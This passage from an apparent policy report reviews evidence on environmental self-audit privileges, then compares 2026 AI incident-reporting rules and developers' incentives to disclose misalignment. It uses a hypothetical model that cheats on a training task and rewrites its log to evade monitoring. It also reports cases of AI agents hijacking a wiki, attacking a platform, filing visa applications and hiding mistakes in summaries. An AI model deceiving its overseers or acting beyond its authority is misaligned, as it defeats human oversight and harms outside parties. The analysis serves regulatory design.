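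The effect of penalty mitigation is the hardest to isolate because the EPA introduced the Audit Policy nationwide all at once, leaving no firms outside it for comparison. The closest test is Stafford's comparison of states with and without their own self-policing policies. Facilities in states with these policies were slightly more likely to disclose violations, but this result was also not statistically significant among large generators. Pfaff and Sanchirico's work shows what kinds of violations firms disclosed to the EPA, but not how many they would have found or disclosed without reduced penalties.

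The threat of inspection has the most consistent support as a reason firms audit and disclose. The studies of who discloses support it, with Stretesky's result as the main exception. In the NCSL's survey, about 90 percent of auditing facilities said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors did was a very important reason to audit, while only a third said the same about more lenient inspections or enforcement. However, every firm in these studies could already claim the federal discount, so the studies do not show that inspections alone would lead firms to disclose.

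Disclosures also remained few compared with the violations regulators found themselves. In 2001, regulators detected violations at about 1 in 100 of the facilities in Stafford's study, about twenty times the share that disclosed one (5 in 10,000).

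## Testing whether rewards improved compliance or hid wrongdoing

So few facilities disclosed violations that disclosures alone could not have reduced pollution much. Rewards may have done more good by leading firms to find and fix problems without telling anyone, or done harm by helping firms hide violations that regulators would otherwise have punished. Both could have happened, since a privilege might lead some firms to fix leaks and let others hide evidence of theirs. Whether facilities complied better once the rewards were available is therefore a separate question from whether the rules concealed violations.

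### What a waiver should do to compliance

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, first worked out what a penalty reduction should do if nothing else changes. Her reasoning applies to the firm in the earlier worked example, which expected to pay $20,600 if it did not audit and $16,000 if it audited under a full waiver. Suppose the firm could also rule out the violation by spending more on training and equipment. It will choose the cheapest of the three options.

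| Cost of ruling out the violation | Without the waiver | With the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | Prevents the violation | Prevents the violation |
| $18,000 | Prevents the violation | Audits, discloses and repairs |
| $25,000 | Takes its chances | Audits, discloses and repairs |

At $18,000, the waiver leads the firm to stop preventing the violation and rely on finding it afterwards, while at $25,000 it leads a firm that did nothing to start auditing. If fines and inspections stay the same, a reward of this kind therefore cannot increase the number of firms that comply from the start. It can still help the environment if the extra repairs outweigh the extra violations. To raise compliance, regulators would have to spend less time on firms that police themselves and more on the rest.

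Stafford expected little effect on deliberate violations. A firm that knows it is breaking the law doesn't need an audit to find out, and complying in the first place would usually have been cheaper than disclosing and repairing the violation later.

### Hazardous-waste violations

Stafford then studied about 9,500 established facilities that generated large quantities of hazardous waste or managed it, using records from 1992 to 2001. For each year, she noted whether inspectors had found at least one violation, excluding violations that firms had disclosed under the Audit Policy. As in her study of disclosures, she estimated the chance of an inspection jointly with the outcome, which here was a violation. The table gives her estimates for a representative facility as each rule is added to the earlier ones.

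| Rules in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| Plus state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Plus state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| Plus state penalty mitigation | 22% | 12% |

The decline after the Audit Policy took effect is the least certain of these results. Because the policy covered every firm, Stafford could only compare the years before it with the years after, and Guerrero and Innes point out that she did not control for changes over time that affected every state. The policy's general effect on violations was also not statistically significant. Violations fell significantly at facilities with operating permits and in one EPA region, but rose at facilities that received waste from elsewhere and in another region.

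State laws offer a better test because some states passed them and others did not. Violations were less likely in states with privilege or penalty mitigation. They were slightly more likely in states with immunity. Stafford says this increase meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the figures she prints for it fall short. She concluded that there was little basis for claiming that the federal and state policies had reduced compliance.

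Stafford measured the violations that inspectors found, so her data can't distinguish a facility that fixed its problems from one that hid them well. She interpreted the fall in violations under privilege as a sign that firms were catching problems before they became violations. But privilege also keeps documents from inspectors, which could reduce the number of violations they find.

Concealment probably does not explain the whole effect of privilege. The chance of a violation fell from 18 to 15 percent. For concealment to explain that entire drop, inspectors would have had to depend on audit reports to find about one violation in six. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey cited by Hester, only 9 percent of firms said their audit findings had ever been disclosed against their will, and regulators were presumably only some of the people who obtained them.

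### Toxic emissions

Guerrero and Innes objected that Stafford's data treated a facility with one record-keeping violation the same as a facility with several serious ones. In a 2008 draft, they instead used a more direct measure of environmental performance, the toxic emissions that facilities reported to the EPA, along with the number of Clean Air Act inspections. Their 22,408 observations covered 93 industries across the fifty states from 1989 to 2003. They compared each industry in each state with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes in each year.

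They expected privilege and immunity to have opposite effects. In their model, either protection leads firms to audit more but take less care. They guessed that the extra audits would matter more under privilege, and the loss of care more under complete immunity, under which a firm that reports an accident pays only for the repair. Their theory allowed for either result, and the data matched their guess.

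| State law | Stafford: chance of a violation | Guerrero and Innes: toxic emissions | Guerrero and Innes: inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | 3 points lower | 8.1% to 15.7% lower | 5% to 15% fewer |
| Complete immunity | 1 point higher | 4.5% to 11.7% higher | 7% to 17% more |
| Penalty mitigation | 4 points lower | Lower, but not always significantly | 5% to 10% fewer |

Every effect has the same direction in both studies, although their data and methods differ. However, most states that passed one protection also passed the other. Guerrero and Innes count 20 states with both, four with only privilege and two with only immunity. In a state with both, the estimated effects mostly cancel out, leaving emissions about 4 percent lower.

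The separate estimates therefore depend heavily on the six states with only one protection, and on a few that passed the two at different times. Researchers disagree on which states these are. Stafford lists Rhode Island as the only state with immunity alone, Guerrero and Innes add New Jersey, and the EPA's list also includes Minnesota. The large number of observations does not solve this problem, because a state's law applies to all its industries at once.

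States also did not pass these laws at random, which could bias the results. If a legislature acted because its industries were expanding, emissions might have risen afterwards with or without immunity. Guerrero and Innes reply that the average industry in their data produced less than 0.2 percent of its state's emissions, too little to have influenced the law by itself. But they also note that these industries together produced most of the emissions in the data, and industries can lobby together.

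Another weakness of the emissions data is that firms report the figures themselves under EPCRA. Failing to file EPCRA reports was also the violation firms disclosed most often to the EPA. If an immunity law led firms to file reports they had previously missed, recorded emissions would rise even if pollution did not. Some of the increase under immunity may therefore reflect more honest reporting. Many toxic emissions are also legal, so a change in emissions does not necessarily mean a change in compliance.

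Neither study had data on how many audits firms carried out. Both attribute the benefits of privilege to increased auditing, but the NCSL's survey of large manufacturers found no more auditing in states with audit laws. Privilege may have made existing audits more candid or thorough, or it may have encouraged audits at facilities the survey did not cover. Alternatively, something else about those states may have reduced their emissions.

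The journal version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again reported that privilege tended to reduce pollution and that sweeping immunity increased it. Its summary no longer mentioned a benefit from limited penalty reductions. In the draft, that benefit was greatest under laws that covered only small businesses, which just two states had, so the result was always fragile. The case against complete immunity is somewhat stronger because the finding remained in the published version and fits the theory, but it also relies on comparing too few states.

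### Did firms that disclosed improve?

Toffel and Short followed the facilities that used the Audit Policy, rather than comparing states. In their 2007 draft, they found that facilities' records of compliance with the Clean Air Act improved after they disclosed a violation. In their 2008 version, they also examined abnormal events that released toxic pollution. These became less common on average after facilities committed to policing themselves, but the improvement appeared only among facilities that already had clean records. In their published 2011 article, they report that firms that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and conclude that these firms deserved the lighter enforcement they received.

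The main difficulty in showing that rewards improved compliance is that better-run firms may be more likely to disclose. Suppose a company appoints a new environmental manager, who starts regular audits, reports a violation the audits uncover and retrains the staff. The company's record improves after the disclosure, but the appointment caused both, and both would have happened even if the EPA had offered no reward.

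Toffel and Short asked whether disclosure reliably indicates that a firm is policing itself, a question they could answer without knowing what caused the improvement. A regulator can therefore treat disclosure as a sign of good management when deciding where to send inspectors, at least for firms with clean records. But this evidence does not establish whether a reward would change what firms do, which a legislature needs to know when deciding whether to create one.

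Less scrutiny could also make compliance appear to improve. Regulators inspected many of these facilities less often after they disclosed, and fewer inspections can mean fewer recorded violations. In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short add that inspectors might reward a firm's candour by citing it for fewer of the violations they see. Releases of toxic pollution are a better measure in this respect, because they do not depend on whether an inspector writes a citation.

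Toffel and Short review research on other kinds of private monitoring, which has had mixed results. In Los Angeles, the US Department of Labor encouraged clothing companies to monitor their sewing contractors. The companies and the monitors they hired carried out more than 10,000 audits in 1998, ten times the number of government inspections. Esbenshade found that the monitoring was erratic and often ignored the department's guidelines, but Weil found that contractors whose buyers monitored them committed fewer and less serious minimum-wage violations. These contractors were monitored by their customers rather than monitoring themselves. By contrast, studies of voluntary programmes, including those that ask firms to go beyond the law, found very little effect.

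### What the Texas records reveal

Texas has one of the fuller records of how firms use an audit law. It received 839 disclosures in fiscal year 2019, a level that Hester describes as typical of the programme since it began. That was more than the EPA portal received nationally in any single fiscal year from 2016 to 2020.

Immunity may persuade firms to come forward when a reduced penalty would not. Alternatively, firms in Texas may choose the state programme over the federal one because its terms are better, and would otherwise have disclosed to the EPA. In that case, the Texas programme has not revealed any more violations, but it lets firms keep what they saved by not complying. This may make little difference, because the EPA rarely collected those savings from firms that disclosed. Texas and the EPA may also count disclosures differently, so the comparison is rough.

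Firms also gave notice of 2,421 audits in 2019. If every disclosure came from a different audit, about two-thirds of the audits led to no disclosure. Some of these firms presumably found nothing. Others may have repaired a violation without reporting it, or found one and left it alone. Firms can also claim the privilege without notifying the state, so some audits may appear in neither count. The figures are therefore consistent with both clean plants and hidden violations.

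The number of disclosures also does not measure the size of the penalties that firms avoided. The state would give up much less in penalties by granting immunity for 839 late forms than for 839 illegal discharges. To estimate the amount, a researcher would need to know the nature of each violation and the penalty the state would normally have sought.

Hester reports that Colorado's deputy solicitor general and the head of litigation support at Texas's environmental agency both endorsed their states' privilege laws in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 1996. The Texas act was only a year old, so the testimony is little evidence of its long-term effects. Hester also reports claims that compliance improved in states with strong audit laws, but describes the improvements only as alleged.

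In 2016, environmental advocates asked the EPA to take away Texas's authority over air and water permits, arguing that the public had too little opportunity to obtain information and oppose permits. Hester mentions the petition as a sign that old conflicts could return. The petition concerned permits rather than audits, so it is not evidence that the audit act concealed violations.

### Disputes over audit reports

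A dispute between a regulator and a firm over a report can reveal what a privilege would have hidden. One example is OSHA's use of BP's audits, although it concerned workplace safety and the agency's own policy rather than a state privilege. If a binding privilege had covered the audits, inspectors would have had to find the violations another way. Critics of privilege can point to the hazards that might have stayed hidden, while supporters can point to the judge's criticism of OSHA and the possibility that other refineries would write less candid reports.

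Hester lists other cases in which federal courts sided with OSHA. In 2011, a court in Illinois allowed the agency to demand an insurer's safety assessment of a grain elevator, despite a claim of audit privilege. In 2013, a court in Wisconsin accepted that a demand for a company's audit report raised concerns under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but held that OSHA could seek the report if it had an independent reason to investigate. The federal court that refused to apply the Texas privilege to emissions tests in a Clean Air Act case reached a similar result.

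The firms in these cases tried to withhold information and failed. The rulings are a poor guide to how often shielding succeeds, because if a regulator accepts a claim of privilege and drops its request, there is no ruling. Hester says he has worked on disputes in which the EPA demanded audits that state law protected, yet he found no reported enforcement decision that relied on such an audit. Some disputes evidently end without a public record of who won.

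### Why concealment is hard to count

To count the violations that a privilege conceals, a researcher would need to know which audits firms would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 firms in a state audit under a privilege. One audit in five finds a violation, and firms fix three-quarters of the violations they find. Without the privilege, regulators would have obtained one in ten of the audit reports and penalised any violations in them.

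| | If 600 of the firms would have audited anyway | If all 1,000 would have audited anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Extra violations that firms repair | 60 | 0 |
| Violations that escape a penalty | 12 | 20 |
| Of these, violations left unrepaired | 3 | 5 |

The privilege seems worthwhile in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it protects violators and achieves nothing. The state would see the same 1,000 audits in both cases, assuming firms reported them. Surveys of auditing before and after a law could help distinguish the two cases, but only if the state began them before the law took effect.

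Rewards that depend on disclosure can also leave gaps in the record. Stafford found that the EPA's office for the upper Midwest listed 31 self-disclosure cases on its website, but only seven appeared in the agency's public docket. The office resolved nine of the 31 by letter, without filing a formal complaint, because the firms met all the conditions. A researcher who relied on the docket would have missed most of the cases, including some in which the firm received the full reward.

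A legislature that wanted to measure concealment would have to require better records from the start:

- **Every protected audit.** Firms would have to notify the state when they began an audit, even if they wanted only the privilege.
- **The result of each audit.** At the end, the firm would report how many violations it found, how serious they were, and when it repaired them. Firms that found nothing would report that too, so that a clean audit did not look the same as an unreported violation.
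- **Every use of the privilege.** When a firm refused to hand over a report, it would record who had asked for it and what kind of information it withheld. The state could then count claims that never reached a judge.
- **The penalty forgone.** For each violation that received immunity, the regulator would calculate the gravity-based penalty and economic benefit it would normally have sought.
- **Random inspections.** The state would inspect some facilities chosen by lot, whether or not they had audited. This would give it a measure of compliance that did not depend on which firms regulators already suspected.

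These records would still depend on firms describing their own audits honestly. An independent examiner could check them by reading a random sample of the privileged reports in confidence and comparing each with the firm's summary. If the examiner read 100 reports and found unrepaired violations in ten, the share among all privileged reports would probably be between about 4 and 16 percent, which is precise enough to show whether the abuse is rare or common.

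The examiner would need access to firms' files, and the firms would need legal protection. If a regulator could use the examiner's findings to impose penalties, firms would again have a reason to avoid candid audits, the problem that led legislatures to create the privilege. The examiner could publish totals without naming firms and alert the regulator only to an immediate danger. The state would then have to accept that some violations the examiner knew about would go unpunished.

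## Checking what AI developers now gain or lose by disclosing

In late 2026, the law required AI developers to report some dangerous behaviour by their models, and some developers voluntarily disclosed other cases. They could expect little in return for either kind of disclosure. The rules came from US states, the European Union, federal agencies and the companies themselves, and most covered physical harm or security breaches rather than misalignment that developers found privately.

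To compare what a developer gains and loses by disclosing, suppose a developer is training an unreleased model to write software. An engineer reading the training records notices that the model cheated on a task and then rewrote its own log so that the company's monitoring software would miss the cheating. The model has not harmed anyone or accessed any outside system.

### California's clause on deceptive models

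California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
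- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on deception is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. The rewritten log meets most of its conditions, since the model misled its developer's monitoring during ordinary training. Whether it meets the last condition depends on catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could argue that hiding a failed software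 test falls far short of this. It could also argue the opposite, because a model that evades monitoring on a small task might do so on a dangerous one. The developer makes this judgement first, and the state may never hear about a case if the developer decides it does not qualify.

The exclusion for evaluations has a similar effect. If the engineer had found the same behaviour in a test the company built to tempt the model into cheating, the company would not have to report it as an incident. This removes one reason to avoid such tests, but it also lets the developers who test hardest keep their most informative results to themselves.

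A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the EPA's Audit Policy, the act does not define discovery, so a company might claim that the 15 days began only when managers accepted an engineer's conclusion that an incident had occurred. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

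The act doesn't penalize the deception itself or reduce penalties for developers who report it. But a report can expose a violation of another requirement. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the same $1 million maximum penalty applies if they don't. If the framework promised that staff would review all training logs weekly, and the engineer found the rewritten log after two months, the report would be evidence that the company had broken its promise. An EPA-style reward would reduce the penalty for that lapse, but SB 53 leaves the matter to the attorney general's discretion.

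Developers do get some confidentiality. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot use that law to obtain one, although the state may share it with other government bodies. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt too, and they might include findings that fall short of an incident.

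The fine is small for a company of this size. If the developer expected reporting to cost $5 million in delay and lost business, a maximum fine of $1 million would not make reporting cheaper than staying silent, even if the state were certain to find out. The company would have other reasons to report, including a separate penalty for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

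### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act closely follows California's definition of a reportable incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, instead of California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

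The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more of what developers find in their own testing. It included incidents of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording does not require deception and has no exception for staged tests. A legislature that wanted more reports could use it again, but this would give developers more reason to test less.

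In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty applies to companies that do not sign. The code sets the deadline for a first report by the kind of harm involved:

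| Incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The rewritten log fits none of these categories. The developer would have to report it within five days if the model had then copied its own weights to an outside server. The code also covers private findings through the safety report that signatories must send the AI Office before releasing each model in the EU. That report must cover the risk of losing control of the model, so it should include evidence that the model evades monitoring. But the developer need not send it until release, so a model that stays inside the company for a year could deceive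 its developer throughout that time without the deception appearing in any such report.

European penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If reporting an incident would cost that company €50 million, the threat of the maximum fine makes reporting worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes one in six. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This resembles penalty mitigation, but it rewards the company for taking part in the code rather than for disclosing a particular violation.

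### Defences for violations that developers find themselves

Texas and Colorado have each written an AI statute that rewards companies for finding their own violations. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few practices, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company can cure, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it cannot, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

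A company is not liable under the act for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The same applies to a violation it discovers through feedback from others, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

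This defence is more generous than any of the environmental rules in one respect, because it does not require the company to tell the state what it found or to correct it. An AI company could therefore find a violation in March, leave it in place and raise the defence when the attorney general sued in September. The act does give the attorney general some leverage through a separate procedure. The state must give the company 60 days' notice before suing, and a company that wants to avoid the suit through this procedure has to fix the problem and describe the fix in writing.

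The defence also helps companies less than it appears to, because the bans apply to companies that act with a prohibited intent. A company that builds a system in order to discriminate knows this without testing it, just as Stafford's deliberate polluters knew they were polluting without an audit. The defence mostly helps a company whose managers discover that one of their teams has done this. It does not help the developer with the rewritten log, because an AI system deceiving its developer is not a banned use.

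Colorado's AI act of 2024 has a better-designed defence. The act covers systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, and requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Since a company can breach that duty without knowing it, testing can reveal violations that would otherwise continue. The company has a defence if it discovers the violation through red-teaming, internal review or feedback it encouraged, corrects it, and otherwise complies with NIST's framework or an equivalent. The act also requires developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days when testing shows that a system in use has probably caused discrimination.

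Unlike the Texas defence, the Colorado clause requires the developer to cure the violation, and the reporting duty gives the state a chance to check the cure. In 2025, under pressure to rewrite the act, Colorado's legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. The 2024 wording is therefore more useful as a template than as a guide to what Colorado enforces. Like the Texas defence, it does not cover a model that misleads its own developer.

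### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, with six reports of unexpected behaviour. The framework covers the kind of finding that most statutes miss. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* says the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In one of the six reports, a model altered its own summaries to hide mistakes, much like the model in the example.

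OpenAI adopted the framework after criticism of what it had not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring and that the company knew but kept quiet. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to write criteria for unauthorized activity that falls short of a breach.

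Any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then assign the case to one of three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
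| Large investigation | Complex, for example because a third party is involved | None |

OpenAI's target of 12 business days is a little over two weeks, about the same as California's 15 days and shorter than the EPA's 21, and its reports go to the public rather than to an agency. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the cases likely to matter most. It said that its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July would have been one of the cases without a deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The simplest cases also get the fastest decisions in the EPA's portal.

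An employee who flags a case can ask OpenAI to publish it, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that technical staff decide. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that senior safety and alignment leaders review each case first. All of them work for OpenAI, which may lose business from what they publish. No outside body can order publication or see the cases that OpenAI rejects.

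A published report has to explain what happened, any harm it caused, how the company discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has fixed the problem, so outside researchers can examine the evidence before any retraining that might only hide the behaviour.

OpenAI said the six reports are individual cases and do not indicate how often its models misbehave. CNA adds that they did not cover every known case or reflect the worst ones. Readers cannot tell whether the six reports came from seven flagged cases or seven hundred. Regulators had the same problem when they counted environmental disclosures without knowing the number of audits. OpenAI could largely solve it by reporting each quarter how many cases staff flagged and how many it declined to publish.

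OpenAI said it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government. For now, if OpenAI keeps a finding private, it breaks only its own policy, unless the finding also meets a legal definition such as California's.

### From a demand to an offer of relief

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials and advisers, on 4 October 2026. Its name follows his order that federal agencies call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Days before the announcement, six companies had signed a one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations.

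Later that month the force issued a much sterner statement, after Anthropic told officials that one of its test models had sent visa applications through the State Department's website. The force said that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage was a national security duty and "not optional", according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, demanded immediate and full transparency from the company. The force also said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

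UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the statement named no penalty and no way of checking compliance. An advisory group cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so a developer that ignored the demand would have broken no new law. But it would have risked displeasing officials who could influence contracts and investigations. Other developers could see that Anthropic's report led to a public rebuke. Colorado's health department sent brewers a similar signal when it fined Coors, whether or not the fine was justified.

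The force appeared undecided about making the duty formal. At its first meeting, it planned protocols for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) but did not discuss new laws, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. On 17 October Clayton said that it was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him telling developers whose products hack a website that "you are responsible". The force has until the start of February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

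On 12 November the force met again and discussed easing liability. News organizations gave different accounts of who would benefit.

- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's account, relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. In this version, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. It credits the news site Semafor with the earlier report of the meeting.
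- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, citing an administration spokesperson, says the force discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treats standards for AI developers to report safety incidents as a separate item on the agenda.
- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

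In the second and third accounts, the relief is for victims. If a developer's agent broke into a bank, the bank could safely report its weak defences, but the developer would remain exposed. In the Bloomberg account, the developer might benefit too. The victims-only reading has somewhat better support, because CNA's source spoke officially and Geller describes the same beneficiaries. It also fits Clayton's insistence that developers answer for what their products do. Until an agency publishes terms that include AI developers, a drafter should not assume that the recommendation protects them.

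Even read as generously as possible, the recommendation is a weak reward. Agencies do not have to follow it, and it cannot stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. A firm that reports in the second month would need to know whether an agency could use the report against it in the fourteenth month. The Audit Policy settles many such questions in writing. The accounts of the November meeting also do not mention any duty for firms to correct the problems they report.

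The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about digital threats. CNA noted that the act would expire in December, so companies could face more legal risk for sharing such information just as the force was recommending that they share more.

### Guidance for prosecutors and for laboratories

The Justice Department formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force through a 13 October memorandum, which it made public on 5 November. The task force's jobs include coordinating criminal and civil cases and writing guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures (National Law Review, 2026). One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said the department would use its legal tools as a deterrent and strengthen routine reporting of risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

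The department announced the compliance guidance on 3 December. STL.News' *DOJ AI compliance guidance places corporate oversight at the center* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasizes limits on what automated systems may do without approval, ongoing monitoring, and independent testing. It applies to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and on what terms to settle.

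This gives a developer some reason to search for misalignment. If its agent commits a computer crime, a record of careful testing could help the developer, just as systematic discovery helps a polluter under the Audit Policy. But that record helps only when prosecutors are considering a crime, and the model that rewrote its log didn't commit one. The announcement, as STL.News describes it, also doesn't offer credit for disclosing what the tests find. A company that wants such credit has to rely on the department's general policy on corporate self-disclosure.

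The most useful federal guidance for a finding inside a laboratory has no legal force. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their new term, "SI control incident". An agent causes one when, without being told to, it does something significant that undermines the rules or safeguards its operator uses to confine it to its task or keep people in charge of it.

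A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The definition does not require harm to an outsider or exclude behaviour that emerges in a test, so it fits the rewritten log better than California's does, provided the developer considers the action significant. Events that nearly became incidents count as near-misses. The definition excludes actions that an operator or attacker instructed the agent to take. It would also exclude a model's lie in answer to a question, if the lie compromised no control.

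The table sorts these measures by whether they would reach a developer's private finding of deception.

| Measure | Force | Would it cover deception found inside a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Yes, if the model subverted controls outside a staged test and catastrophic risk rose materially |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU code, incident reports | Way to meet a legal duty | No, unless serious harm or a breach follows |
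| EU code, model reports | Way to meet a legal duty | Yes, but normally only by the time of release |
| Texas defence | Law | No, unless the behaviour is also a banned use |
| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | Yes |
| Federal incident practices | Voluntary | Yes, if the model compromised a control |
| October demand | Statement without penalties | Doubtful, since it concerned security incidents |
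| November recommendation | Advice to agencies | No, it covers cybersecurity incidents only |
| Justice Department guidance | Guidance to prosecutors | No, unless there may have been an offence |

The measures that cover private deception do not reduce penalties for developers that report it. Only the Texas defence and the November recommendation offer such relief, and neither covers private deception. OpenAI's explanation of the wiki episode shows how easily a case can fall outside both kinds of measure, since a company can accurately say that an unauthorized action was not a security incident.

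### Costs that no regulator controls

A regulator can waive its own fine but not the other consequences of a disclosure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, raised this problem about Gold Eagle, a federal programme in which AI developers and others share newly found software vulnerabilities and information about model behaviour. FDD (2026) warned that companies would hesitate to share if doing so exposed them to liability, raised antitrust concerns or damaged their reputations.

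**Lawsuits.** Someone harmed by a model could cite a disclosure as evidence that the developer knew the model was unreliable. California exempts these reports from public records requests, but that would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its report. An audit privilege could address this risk, but none of the AI measures contains one.

A company that has told investors that its safeguards work may face claims that it misled them if it later discloses misalignment. Even if no one sues, a disclosure just before a share sale could lower the price.

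**Customers.** A bank choosing between two models may avoid one because its developer reported that the model hides mistakes. The other developer may not have looked for this problem, so the bank could end up with the worse model.

When a developer reports misalignment in detail, its competitors learn for free where to look and how to test. Other brewers benefited in the same way from Coors's study.

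If a developer discloses misalignment, officials, employees or the public may demand that it stop training. Waiving fines does not compensate for weeks of lost work, which may cost a leading developer more than all the penalties in the state laws combined.

Staying silent is also risky, and the risk depends on who else can discover the behaviour. An agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves evidence there. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had publicized them. But when a model deceives its developer during training, the evidence may never leave the company.

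Suppose a developer expects any disclosure to cost it $20 million in lost business and delay, and expects to lose $100 million if someone else exposes an incident it concealed. Disclosure is then cheaper when the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. The developer would report a break-in if it put that chance at 50 percent, because silence would cost $50 million on average. If it put the chance at 5 percent for deception in the laboratory, it would stay silent, at an expected cost of $5 million. California's maximum fine would add only $50,000 to that expected cost.

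Such a finding would mainly get out through employees, who could lose their jobs for revealing it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi writes that the researchers believe they were fired for safety advocacy, which OpenAI denies, and predicts that others will speak less freely. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organization. SB 53 protects certain safety employees when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but not when they share the same information with a private research group. If the dismissals convince employees at other companies that talking to outsiders will get them fired, exposure becomes less likely, and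 a developer has less reason to disclose deception that it alone has seen.

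## Writing the conditions for rewarding a developer who finds deception

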